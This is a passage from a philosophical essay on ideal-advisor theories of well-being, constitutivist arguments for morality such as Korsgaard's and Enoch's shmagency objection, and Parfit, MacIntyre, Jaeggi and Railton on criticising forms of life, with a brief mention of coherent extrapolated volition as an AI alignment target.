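Some philosophers avoid these problems by not idealising desires at all. Donald Hubin, in *Hypothetical Motivation* (1996), relies on what people actually want for its own sake. The man who mistakes petrol for gin wants the petrol only as a means to a drink he will enjoy, so we can call drinking it a mistake without asking what he would want if he knew more. Mark Murphy also works with actual desires in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999). Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999), gives priority to desires the person identifies with more strongly.

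Enoch thinks that these theorists still have to explain why some desires count and others don't. Hubin at least can explain this easily. The man wants the petrol only as a means to something it can't give him, so by his own standards he gains nothing from getting it.

Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) handles Sobel's examples differently, proposing that whether something is good for a person depends on the attitude she would have to it if she got it. If the man eats the pineapple he will like it, so it would be good for him. If the woman marries her sweetheart she will come to wish she hadn't, so the marriage would not be good for her. Neither judgment requires a fully informed self. The difficulty is that getting something can create the desire for it. A drug may be so addictive that everyone who takes it is glad to have it, and many people would see that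 as a reason to avoid it.

Dale Dorsey's *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012) keeps a modest form of idealisation. On his view, a person's good depends on what she would believe to be good for her if her beliefs about it were coherent and complete. A woman might believe that only honest friendships are good for her, but also that a particular friendship based on flattery is good for her. Her beliefs don't determine whether that friendship is good for her until she resolves the conflict, which she can do without becoming a very different person. But Dorsey's test may not help Celie, whose low opinion of herself could be coherent with all her other beliefs.

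### Which self to consult

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith writes that he had long been inclined to think things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value them. He came to doubt that this view gives people a single standard to follow, because someone has to decide how to idealise them.

In some cases, it seems easy to work out what a fully informed self would want. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Once he knows, he will stop worrying about its happiness. But Denny already knows that the money he wants to spend on a grand piano could save several lives. Carlsmith supposes that Denny would give the money away if he imagined those lives more vividly. He might instead buy the piano if he vividly imagined playing it every evening, and the facts don't determine how much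 time he should spend imagining each.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a novel turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, he may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards he would believe that it had shown him a better way to live. We need to know which view is right to decide whether his idealised self should have read the novel, but the idealised self was supposed to answer that sort of question.

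The order in which a person learns things might also matter. Ruth-Plus might end up with different values if she lived as a nun before she lived as a barrister than if she did the reverse. Carlsmith adds that a being who knew everything would be very unlike him. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines for reasons no human could understand. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The galactic version insists that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or lost touch with what he cares about.

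He considers letting people choose their own form of idealisation, but their present preferences about that may conflict or be mistaken. Letting their idealised selves choose is circular, like telling people who can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. Many procedures would also lead the people who undergo them to approve of them, just as someone who has been brainwashed may be grateful for it.

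In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by humanity's idealised wishes, which he called its coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would do what people alive today would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. It would act on these wishes only where most people's agreed. For example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza toppings. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that Yudkowsky needs a good enough way of finding out what people value, whereas an ideal-advisor theorist has to define it. The AI could therefore model many versions of a person, who would vote and bargain like members of a parliament. None of these versions would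 have to live every life and forget it, though they might still think the actual person would be better off dead.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that all disagreements are misunderstandings about what everyone's better self would endorse. They argue that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts between people who really want different things, and that the search for a common goal may lead one group to impose its values on others. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for such conflicts, since the AI isn't meant to act on wishes that still conflict after idealisation. But someone has to decide how to idealise people and how the imagined parliament votes, and those decisions could favour one group over another.

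Carlsmith allows that different forms of idealisation may lead to the same values, or to values similar enough for most purposes. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if his idealised selves disagreed about much else. But he doesn't think that agreement among them would settle what he should do. A friend was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self, because what people would want under various conditions is one more fact about them, and they still have to choose what to do about it.

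If he is right, ideal-advisor accounts can do little to show that Hume's sensible knave has a reason to be honest. The knave might be idealised by spending a year imagining the lives of the people he cheats, or by spending it imagining what their money could buy. Both could give him the same facts, but he might emerge from the first wanting to be honest and from the second wanting to cheat more cleverly. His present goals may give him no reason to trust one of these selves over the other. To show that he has a reason to be honest whichever he trusts, a goal-based theorist would have to find an aim that he can't give up.

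## Aims that every agent has by being an agent

Some philosophers think that everyone who acts has a certain aim simply because they are acting. Philosophers call this approach *constitutivism*. A *constitutive aim* is one without which something would not count as an action, or someone would not count as an agent. Hume's sensible knave could stop wanting money, and he never wanted to be just, but on this view he has the constitutive aim whatever he does. If stealing defeats that aim, he fails by a standard of his own, which he shares with everyone else who acts.

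*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) uses chess, the usual illustration, to explain two principles from the philosopher Paul Katsafanas. The first is that an activity has a constitutive aim if everyone engaged in it has that aim, and if having it is part of what makes their behaviour an instance of that activity. The second is that whatever people aim at is a standard of success for what they are doing. Leaving draws and resignations aside, chess players aim at checkmate. Someone who has no interest in checkmate and moves the pieces to make a pretty pattern isn't playing chess. A player who overlooks a chance to give checkmate is playing badly, and nobody has to persuade him that checkmate matters, because he was trying to achieve it.

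A constitutivist doesn't need an imaginary advisor, because the actual agent already has the aim. She can accept that reasons depend on goals, and deny only that people's goals differ too much to give everyone the same reasons. But she has to find an aim that everyone who acts has, and that no one can fully achieve while acting immorally.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), started from the fact that agents act for purposes. He argued that every agent must accept the following claims, on pain of contradicting herself:

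1. She acts for some purpose, so she regards that purpose as good, at least in the sense that she thinks it worth pursuing.
2. She can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods.
3. She therefore has a right to freedom and well-being, and other people ought not to take them away.
4. She has this right simply because she is an agent with purposes.
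5. Every other agent with purposes therefore has the same right.

This argument is ambitious because it starts from something even the knave does and ends with rights that he violates whenever he robs someone.

The argument depends on the step from needing freedom to having a right to it. Gewirth says that an agent who denied having the right would be accepting that others may take her freedom away, which she can't accept if she must have freedom. But a goalkeeper who wants to win must stop the striker from scoring, and she needn't think that the striker ought not to score. Bernard Williams similarly objected that an agent can be determined to defend her freedom without believing that anyone else has a reason to respect it. If that is all she has to accept, the last step shows only that every other agent must be equally determined to defend their own freedom.

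### Korsgaard on identity and unity

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from self-consciousness. A person can notice that she wants to do something and ask whether to do it, so she needs reasons. Korsgaard thinks these reasons come from the person's *practical identities*, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as being a mother, a teacher or a Catholic. Someone who values herself as a teacher has a reason to mark her pupils' essays even when she would rather watch television.

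People can give up most of these identities, but Korsgaard argues that they must have at least one, because without one they would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. They need practical identities because they are reflective creatures who need reasons. So anyone who treats a particular identity as a source of reasons must also value being a creature of this kind, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls valuing one's humanity. She then argues that people have to value humanity in others as well.

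G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could also have a practical identity, living by a code of strength and honour that may require him to kill. Korsgaard replied that his obligation to the code is real, but that he has a deeper obligation to give up the role because it conflicts with the value of humanity. This reply works only if her argument that he must value other people's humanity as well as his own succeeds.

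That argument relies on the claim that reasons are public. When a victim cries out that her attacker is hurting her, he can't hear her words as mere noise. Korsgaard thinks that by understanding her, he acknowledges a reason to stop. But a knave has to understand his victims well to deceive them. He can see that a widow has a reason to keep her savings without thinking that he has a reason to leave them alone.

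In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard turned from what agents value to what an action is. An action, unlike a twitch, comes from the person as a whole. She argues that someone who always followed his strongest impulse would be only a series of impulses. For his actions to be his own, he has to choose on principles that apply beyond the present occasion. She concludes that agents unify themselves by following the categorical imperative, Kant's requirement to act only on principles one could will as universal laws. On her view, a bad action is still an action but is defective by the standards for actions, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house but is defective by the standards for houses.

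A person seems to need some stable principles to carry out any long project. But a thief can have a stable principle too, such as always robbing the rich when the police are busy, and it may unify his life very well. To rule out such a principle, Korsgaard has to require that it hold for everyone's reasons, not just for the thief's own reasons on other days. Her later theory therefore still depends on the claim that reasons are public.

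Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, thinks many philosophers misread Korsgaard's theory as mainly an attempt to make morality objective without strange metaphysics. He thinks she was chiefly trying to explain why moral facts matter to agents at all, which she thought realists left mysterious when they treated these facts as "normative entities, as it were wafting by". He agrees that this is the right question, but worries that her answer makes morality too much a matter of each agent's relation to herself.

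### Making sense and seeking resistance

J. David Velleman proposed a less demanding aim. He holds that people who act are always trying, among other things, to do what makes sense to them. In his example, a man walking up Fifth Avenue realises he has no idea what he is doing there and stops until he can remember. The man's wish to understand himself affects everything he does deliberately, even though he didn't set out to pursue it. On this view, the more sense an action makes in light of a person's desires, habits and circumstances, the better their reason for doing it.

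This is plausible as psychology, but it provides little support for morality. A lifelong swindler understands himself when he cheats a customer, and would be puzzled to find himself returning the money. Velleman connects the aim to moral duties only indirectly. He thinks people find it easier to make sense of themselves when they live in ways that others can understand and share, so over time they have reason to develop something like a morality. Even if that is true of a society as a whole, the swindler may still have good reason to keep cheating.

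In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Katsafanas takes two aims from Friedrich Nietzsche. The first is to act in a way that one approves of and would still approve of after learning more about one's motives. A man fails in this aim if he resigns on what he takes to be principle but would be ashamed to discover that he acted out of envy. The second is "will to power", by which Katsafanas means seeking out resistance and overcoming it. He argues that drives such as curiosity move people to act, and that someone with a drive wants to engage in an activity, not just to reach its end. A keen crossword solver, for example, wants a puzzle that is hard for her and doesn't want to be given the answers.

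Katsafanas uses these aims mainly to test the values people already have. An ideal of life without effort, for example, conflicts with will to power. But a burglar who keeps moving on to harder safes does fairly well by both standards. It is also doubtful that everyone who acts is looking for resistance, since most people making a cup of tea would be happy for it to go smoothly.

Constitutivists might treat such cases as exceptions. In *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, Fix (2026) discusses two older claims about action, that people act for the sake of something they see as good and that they have a special practical knowledge of what they are doing. Both claims face apparent counterexamples. Fix takes the claims to be about the capacities people exercise when they act, and argues that this explains how the exceptions are possible and why they seem odd. This is a promising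 way to defend a general account of action. But the case against the knave was that nobody can act without the aim, so it is weaker if some people can.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith earlier argued that fully rational agents would all converge on the same desires. He now argues for a similar conclusion from what agents are. He thinks that knowing what an agent is tells us what a good one is like, as with a knife. An agent is something that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to satisfy its desires, so a perfect agent would do both perfectly.

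These two abilities can conflict. Suppose Anna is investigating a murder and badly wants to believe that her brother is innocent. If she is perfectly good at finding out the truth, she will follow the evidence, but if she is perfectly good at getting what she wants, she may make herself believe in his innocence whatever the evidence shows. Smith resolves the conflict by arguing that an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with her own reasoning. Investigations also take time, so Anna depends on her later self to finish the work properly. An ideal agent must therefore also want to help her later self keep the abilities she needs, and not to interfere with her use of them.

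Smith then extends these desires to cover other people. Anna depends on them as well as on her later self, and he thinks it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to care about only one of the two. He concludes that every ideal agent wants to help people have the capacities to form beliefs rationally and satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere when they use those capacities. Since Smith holds that people have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want, everyone has a reason not to lie, steal or kill.

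The extension to other people is the doubtful step. Anna can't complete her investigation without her later self, but she can complete it without most strangers, and she may do better by deceiving some of them. If she strongly wants to protect her own reasoning and doesn't care about theirs, she may be selfish, but it is hard to see how this stops her from finding out the truth or getting what she wants. Smith's argument requires that the difference between oneself and others be irrelevant to any ideal agent, which is close to what the knave denies.

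### Why be an agent?

In 2006, David Enoch raised an objection that would apply even if one of these arguments worked. He imagines someone who hears Korsgaard's theory and replies, "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" This person is happy to be a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without the constitutive aim, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. Enoch thinks constitutivists must give the shmagent a reason to be an agent, and that they can't find one in the nature of agency, because the shmagent is asking whether to be bound by that nature.

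Examples from games seem to support Enoch. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) describes a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but he ought to leave. The rules of chess give him a reason to move the rook only if he has a reason to be playing, and this would be true even if he couldn't stop. Hille Paakkunainen imagines someone who has made up a game of stealing food from children and can't stop playing it. This person still doesn't seem to have any reason to take the food.

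Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency covers all other activities, since someone is acting whether she plays chess, quits chess or takes up the violin. Second, a person can stop playing chess while she considers whether to play, but she can't stop being an agent while she considers whether to be one, because weighing reasons is something agents do. Even someone contemplating suicide is looking for a good enough reason, so she is still using the standards she is thinking of leaving behind. A being with no interest in those standards might recite Enoch's speech, but Ferrero compares it to a parrot that has learned the sounds.

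Enoch answered that the shmagent doesn't have to be a real person who can win an argument. If a philosopher published a paper arguing that philosophers shouldn't write papers, she might be a hypocrite, but her argument could still be sound, and other philosophers would have to deal with it. He also denied that if people can't help doing something, it follows that they should do it. Ferrero accepts that his own argument doesn't refute every sceptic, but says that it leaves the shmagent "disarmed". Ferrero's argument is a good reply to the claim that constitutivists must persuade someone who stands outside agency, but it doesn't explain why the standards of agency give reasons to those inside it.

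Silverstein thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, because people escape it every time they fall asleep. They can't deliberately leave it without acting, but that doesn't trap them in it, just as he isn't trapped in his office because he has to do something there before he can leave. He distinguishes two questions that Enoch might be asking. One is whether to remain an agent, which a soldier asks when he wonders whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. This is a sensible question, and an agent can answer it by the standards of agency, even if the answer is to give up being an agent. If the constitutive aim were pleasure, for instance, people might have reason to spend less time deliberating, because those who pursue pleasure too keenly often miss it.

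The other question is whether a non-agent has a reason to become an agent. Silverstein argues that this question makes no sense, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to act. For example, he doesn't wake up in the morning for a reason, and it would be absurd to demand one. On the theories he is defending, squirrels don't do anything for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons they have.

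Paakkunainen thinks that constitutivists needn't care whether the shmagent's question makes sense. Tomatoes are red because of how their surfaces reflect light, and whatever explains their redness doesn't itself have to be red. Similarly, the nature of agency could explain why people have reasons without there being a further reason to be an agent. But constitutivists do need to explain why the standards of agency give reasons when those of chess don't. Silverstein suggests that to be a reason for action simply is to be suitably related to the constitutive aim, which Enoch had conceded might be true. If it is, Enoch's objection fails. But this is a substantial claim about what reasons are, and showing that the shmagent's question is confused doesn't establish it.

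### Martians, Saturnians and good-enough advisors

Evan Tiffany argues that constitutivists rely on two ideas of agency. When they say that nobody can opt out of agency, they mean a minimal kind, such as being able to act for reasons, but when they derive moral requirements from it, they mean a much richer kind, such as being committed to the categorical imperative. A person who cannot avoid the minimal kind might easily avoid the richer one.

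Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, replies that this begs the question against Korsgaard, who thinks that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it includes the commitment. He then offers a version of the objection that grants her both points. He imagines intelligent Martians whose ordinary desires and beliefs lead them to do things without any universal principles. He also imagines Saturnians, who are moved by single mental states that both represent the world and push them to act. Both species can weigh facts, reach decisions and explain them when asked. If Korsgaard is right about agency, they are not agents. But they seem to have reasons, and they can ask whether they should become agents.

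Constitutivists would struggle to dismiss a Martian as a parrot or a squirrel. They could say that Martians have a different kind of reason from ours, but Leffler thinks this is disingenuous, because we can imagine Martians as much like ourselves as we please. If constitutivists instead admit that the Martians are agents, then not every agent has the aim that Korsgaard describes. The objection is weaker against Velleman, because it is hard to imagine a Martian who deliberates and explains himself without any interest in making sense.

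Smith's theory avoids this problem, because a person's reasons depend on what an ideal agent would want, and a Martian could have an ideal counterpart too. But Leffler asks why we should listen to a perfect agent rather than one who is good enough. He imagines an advisor who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are incoherent, but they will never affect her advice about dinner if she likes spaghetti bolognese better than all three.

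This matters a great deal for Smith's argument. He gives his ideal agent a concern for strangers only because he thinks she would not be perfectly coherent without it. An advisor who was just coherent enough to learn the truth and get what she wanted might have no such concern, and a knave would much prefer her advice.

### How much morality follows

Samuel reports a near-consensus that a conception of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial yields no substantive morality. Nearly everyone will agree that agents try to do things, but it follows only that an agent who fails at what he is trying to do fails by his own standard, as a burglar does when he can't open the safe. Nearly everyone will also agree that the Mafioso fails by the standards of an agent who must value humanity in everyone, but he can deny that he is such an agent. Even the thinner standards are in dispute. Leffler's *Rationality,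 Shmationality* (2024) applies the shmagency objection to constitutivist theories of rationality, which concern matters such as fitting one's means to one's ends.

One way to get more content is to start from a richer picture of human agency. *Agency as Normative Kind* argues that constitutivists who rely on constitutive aims are really Aristotelians, who judge a thing by the standards of its kind. But people who describe what a good agent is like may be describing what they are used to. Paakkunainen (2026) argues in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism* that common negative assumptions about disability distort judgements about which human capacities are excellent and which are defective, and make it easy to overlook that some disabled ways of acting may be compatible with excellence. For example, someone who makes decisions with an assistant's help may look like a defective agent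 to a philosopher who assumes that good agents decide alone.

Samuel raises a different worry, that constitutivists may be unable to derive duties owed to other people. Suppose someone promises himself to smile at strangers more often. If he then scowls at a passer-by, he breaks his promise, but he did not owe it to her to keep it. Korsgaard made much the same objection to Gauthier's theory, saying it would give a person duties about other people but none that she owes to them. Samuel, following Tarasenko-Struc, thinks the objection applies to Korsgaard too. If people must respect others in order to hold themselves together as agents, a murderer's basic failure is towards himself, even though it involves his victim.

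Samuel proposes that nobody is an agent alone. People become agents by recognising one another as agents, so their relations to others are part of what they are from the start. He doubts that anyone could deduce a list of duties from mutual recognition in the abstract, and thinks it more promising to look at how people recognise one another in actual forms of social life. But a slaveholding society also has ideas about whom to recognise, so this approach needs a way to tell when a form of social life has gone wrong.

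## Judging a way of life by its own criteria

A way of life can go wrong by defeating its own purposes. A critic who could show this would not need any standard that its members reject. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) explains how a theory about what to do can defeat itself, and when this counts against the theory. His results also bear on ways of life, because people who live together usually share such a theory.

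### When everyone succeeds and everyone loses

Parfit begins with the self-interest theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would make their own lives go best. A theory is *indirectly individually self-defeating* if someone would achieve the aims it gives him less well, on the whole, by trying to achieve them. Parfit imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only passing driver a large reward for taking him home. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Both know that once he is home he will gain by not paying, so the driver leaves him there. The stranded man would have done better if he had been trustworthy.

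This doesn't refute the self-interest theory, because the theory implies that the man should become trustworthy if he can. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, the advice wasn't at fault.

A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* if, whenever everyone in a group follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had. The self-interest theory has this defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Parfit claims that ordinary morality also has this defect, because it requires people to give priority to their own children, friends, patients and fellow citizens.

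He gives the example of two parents who can't communicate. Each has a child who is about to suffer two illnesses, one lasting two weeks and the other three. Each parent can prevent either their own child's shorter illness or the other child's longer one. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who helps their own child spares that child two weeks of illness. But if both parents do this, each child is ill for three weeks, rather than the two weeks they would be ill if each parent helped the other's child.

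Parfit thinks such cases show that ordinary morality needs revising but do not refute the self-interest theory. That theory concerns what it is rational for an individual to do, and its defenders never said it would work well as a code for everybody. Morality, however, is on most views about how we should all act. A parent might reply that it would be wrong to neglect one's own child, whatever the results. Parfit answers that this assumes ordinary morality is correct, which is the point at issue. The parents care how long their children are ill, so ordinary morality's failure matters by their own standards.

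In such cases, he proposes, everyone should ideally do what better achieves everyone's aims. If some people won't, the others should still do their share, as long as enough of them do so to leave their own children better off than if nobody did. Suppose that twenty parents can each pay £30 towards a playground, and each payment makes it worth £5 more to every family's children. Seven contributors are enough, since each contributor's children then get £35 of benefit for £30. Each parent could still make their own children £25 better off by keeping the money, so the parents need a moral rule as well as love for their children.

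Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children as much as they do, even though that love could lead them to save fewer children. If two strangers could each save either one of their own four children or three of the other's, love might lead each to save their own. Two children would then live when six could have.

The argument is powerful because it uses only aims the parents already have, but for the same reason it gives no grounds for criticizing people whose shared aims are bad. Parfit shows that a theory can't be directly self-defeating if it gives everyone the same aims, since a group that achieves those aims as well as possible must be following the theory. A society whose members all want to stamp out heresy would therefore pass this test, no matter how many people it burned.

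### Traditions that run out of answers

People who share a way of life also share beliefs and ways of settling disputes, and these can fail too. Alasdair MacIntyre's (1977) *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* starts with ordinary cases. A man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, and they suddenly fire him. Another is sure that the members of a club are his close friends until they vote to keep him out. Each has to work out what is true now and how he misread the evidence for so long.

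In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre applied this idea to whole traditions of thought. A tradition's adherents may find that they have stopped making progress by their own standards. Their usual methods no longer settle disputes and only reveal more contradictions. To end the crisis, they need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the tradition couldn't solve them before, and keep enough of its central beliefs for it to remain the same tradition. If they can't find any, but a rival tradition offers both the solution and the explanation, they have reason by their own standards to admit that the rival is better. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes such a conversion as a move towards greater intelligibility, and therefore not irrational.

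Suppose a clan's members must avenge every killing of a kinsman, because they think this keeps their families safe. Each act of revenge gives another clan a death to avenge, so the families shrink, and the elders can find no remedy in their code. Their neighbours, who leave killers to a court, are safer and can explain that revenge doesn't work because under the clan's code every punishment is also a new offence. The elders can accept this explanation even if they never admired courts before, since all they wanted was to keep their families safe.

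MacIntyre's critics doubt that he can avoid relativism. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel 2015) reports their objection that his theory either contradicts his own view of rationality, on which all reasoning belongs to some tradition, or relies on the standards of his particular tradition. Seipel argues that they are mistaken. But even if he is right, a tradition enters a crisis only when its adherents recognise a problem they can't solve. If the clan valued glory more than safety, the elders might not see the shrinking families as a problem.

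### Forms of life as attempts to solve problems

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who belongs to the Frankfurt School of social criticism founded by Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's generation, has applied similar ideas to social practices. Her essay on Adorno, *No Individual Can Resist*, argues that ethical questions always concern a shared form of life. A couple can decide whether to marry, for example, but they can't decide by themselves what marriage is, or whether employers expect one parent to be at home. Jaeggi is objecting to the view, held by many liberals, that a state should confine itself to questions of justice and leave people to choose their own way of life.

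*Critique of Forms of Life*, published in German in 2013, defines a form of life as a set of connected practices and the attitudes and habits that go with them. Its examples range from community gardens and the nuclear family to capitalism. Forms of life last longer than fashions and are harder to give up. People made them and can change them, but each generation finds them already fixed in laws, buildings and habits.

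In *Towards an immanent critique of forms of life*, Jaeggi (2015) thinks that forms of life are attempts to solve problems, and that this gives us the standards for criticising them. Earlier solutions create some of the problems. People can go hungry anywhere, but unemployment is a problem only where they are expected to live on wages. How people understand a problem also depends on their form of life, so we can't simply compare different societies' answers as if they were answering the same question. But a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that this has limits, because people can't get rid of a practical need by redefining it. For example, a society that fails to bring up its children won't last, whatever its members believe about childhood.

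Jaeggi also denies that we can separate whether a practice works from whether it is good of its kind. Parents who feed their children but terrify them have solved one problem, yet anyone who understands what a family is for would call theirs a bad family.

### Three ways to criticise a practice

Jaeggi distinguishes three kinds of criticism. Take a university that professes to admit students on merit but mostly admits the children of the rich.

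An *external* critic judges the university by a standard from outside it. She might say that all citizens have an equal claim to education, so the university should admit them by lottery. The university can reply that it has never accepted that principle.

An *internal* critic holds the university to the principle it does accept. If the admissions officers are taking bribes, he tells them to stop. This criticism is hard to dismiss, but it leaves the principle unchanged.

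An *immanent* critic asks why the practice keeps falling short of the principle. Perhaps the university measures merit by an examination, and rich parents pay for coaching. Even honest officers who apply the principle strictly will then admit mostly rich students. The critic starts from the university's failure by its own standard, but correcting that failure requires changing both the practice and the principle, and people may have to rethink what they mean by merit.

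The line between internal and immanent criticism is not sharp. Titus Stahl's *What is Immanent Critique?* counts Michael Walzer among those who in effect use the immanent method, because they draw on possibilities that existing practices contain but have not realised. Jaeggi instead treats Walzer as an internal critic.

### A rich society that makes people poor

One of Jaeggi's models for immanent criticism is G. W. F. Hegel's discussion of poverty in *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821). In a market society, people are supposed to support themselves by working, and to gain independence and respect by doing so. But as the market makes some people very rich, it leaves others without work. They lose both their income and the standing that was supposed to come from earning it.

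Hegel considers two remedies. The rich or the state could support the poor, but the poor would then live without working, contrary to the principle of the society and to their own self-respect. Or someone could give them work, but they would then produce more goods when there are already too many for the buyers. Hegel concludes that, despite its wealth, such a society is not rich enough to prevent poverty, and that it will look abroad for new markets and colonies.

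A market society relies on the promise that work will make people independent, since it needs them to look for work and to think of themselves as free when they find it. The unemployed worker's poverty breaks that promise. A medieval serf might have been just as hungry, but nobody had told him that work would make him independent. Nobody has to cheat for the promise to be broken, because employers who dismiss workers and customers who look for bargains are doing what people in a market are expected to do.

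Hegel rejects the second remedy too quickly, because people who get work also earn wages and spend them. Whether markets must produce poverty is a question for economists, which a philosopher can't answer by analysing the idea of a market. The first remedy has also turned out better than he expected, since a worker who has paid into an unemployment fund can draw on it without feeling that she lives on charity. But Jaeggi can welcome this example, because people faced with mass unemployment changed both their institutions and their understanding of independence, which no longer meant never needing help.

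She judges a form of life by whether the people in it can learn, which means recognising their problems, finding out what causes them and changing their practices and norms accordingly. In a bad form of life, something blocks this learning. For example, if people are convinced that the unemployed are lazy, they will respond to each slump by punishing idleness, and they will take the next slump as a sign that they weren't strict enough. Their way of thinking about unemployment is then a problem in addition to unemployment itself.

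Jaeggi's account draws on MacIntyre's crises, Hegel's contradictions, and John Dewey's view of social reform as a kind of experiment. The test doesn't single out one correct way to live, since people might learn equally well in several. That makes it attractive to people who distrust blueprints for society, but it also makes the test's results depend on what counts as a problem.

### Unrest as a sign of failure

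Railton also thinks that societies can learn from their failures, but he judges societies by his own criterion of rightness, which counts everyone's interests equally. He wants to show that facts about rightness in this sense help explain historical events.

Railton's model is a collapsed roof whose rafters ought to have been thicker. Saying that they ought to have been thicker helps explain the collapse, because roofs with rafters that thin tend to fall under heavy snow. Railton calls this *criterial explanation*. We explain an event by how far something fell short of a criterion, given a process that weeds out things that fall short. The process works even if nobody believes in the criterion, so a roof can collapse even if its builder was sure it was sound.

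In society, the process is unrest among groups whose interests an arrangement discounts. Their members are liable to become dissatisfied, even if they and everyone else believe the arrangement is just. The first signs may be low morale or a loss of respect for authority, and people conclude only later that they are being treated unjustly. Their resistance then pressures others to take more account of their interests. Railton's examples include revolts against feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. He adds that many rebels only want to recover customary rights they have lost, though their revolts may still help bring about a new order.

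Much can prevent this. Members of the group may never have learned to want what would be good for them, they may live too far apart to organise, or they may face overwhelming force. So Railton doesn't predict steady progress. But he thinks three broad trends fit his account:

- Moral concern has widened. Many tribes had a single word for themselves and for humanity, and felt few obligations to outsiders. Moral theory today rarely stops short of the whole species.
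- People increasingly justify moral rules by their effects on human interests, where they once appealed to divine commands or codes of honour.
- Agreement came earliest on matters where nearly everyone can harm others and nearly everyone gains from restraint, such as violence, theft and broken promises. It has come much more slowly on slavery, caste, the position of women and help for strangers.

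Railton calls these "simple-minded accounts of a very complex reality". The third trend is the best evidence, because it fits his claim about where the pressure should work well and where it should work badly. But powerful people making concessions to those who can cause trouble for them would explain the trend equally well. On that explanation, unrest pushes a society towards a balance of power, which can be far from counting everyone equally. Children and future generations can't organise a revolt, and Railton accepts that they depend on other people identifying with them.

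Railton's criterion also differs from Jaeggi's in its source. A caste society falls short of it even if nobody there has ever professed to believe in equality, so Railton can condemn societies that live up to everything they profess. But the roof's owner wants the roof to stay up, while the highest caste may not want everyone's interests counted equally, so a society that fails Railton's criterion may still meet its own.

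### The slave society that works

Railton himself mentions the hardest case, plantation slavery in the New World. It was among the most brutal arrangements in history, yet it arose late and lasted for hundreds of years. Judged by the planters' own goals of profit, order and leisure, it often succeeded. The planters also learned from crises. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, Southern legislatures tightened controls on slaves' meetings, preaching and reading.

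No one could rely on unrest to end slavery, either. Parfit's *dilemma of the oppressed* helps explain why. The slaves on an island might all gain if they all rebelled, but each risks torture and death by joining, and one more rebel rarely decides the outcome. A rebellion needs people who will do their share even when it is worse for them, and slaveholders made sure to kill such people first.

One reply is that slaveholding societies contradicted themselves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, made this case in his 1852 Fourth of July speech, which held Americans to the principles of their own Declaration of Independence. It was a powerful argument against people who believed in the Declaration. But defenders of slavery could also resolve the contradiction by rejecting the principle of equality. In 1861, Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, took a more consistent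 but morally worse position than the founders when he said that they had been wrong to think the races equal and that the new government rested on the opposite idea.

Dewey offered a different reply in *Democracy and Education* (1916), arguing that a ruling class that shuts others out also harms itself, because it meets too few people who think differently and its culture becomes sterile. A slave society wastes most of its members' intelligence, so it should be bad at solving problems in the long run. This may well be true, but it makes the case against slavery depend on how well slave societies perform. It also focuses on the harm to slaveholders, when the worst harm was to the people they enslaved.

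### Whose problems count

Jaeggi's critics make the same objection to her view. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that if the ability to learn is the only test, we might have to accept oppressive forms of life whose members reflect on their crises and deal with them adequately. Suppose a government uses cameras, informers and prison camps to end unrest among a minority. It may have been very inventive in doing so.

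Jaeggi could reply that, on her view, a solution has to be good as well as effective, and that a government that silences people who report a problem makes it harder for anyone to learn about that problem, so what looks like learning actually blocks it. She keeps to this approach in *Fortschritt und Regression* (2023), where she treats progress as a process of learning from experience and regression as the systematic obstruction of that process, without adding a separate moral test.

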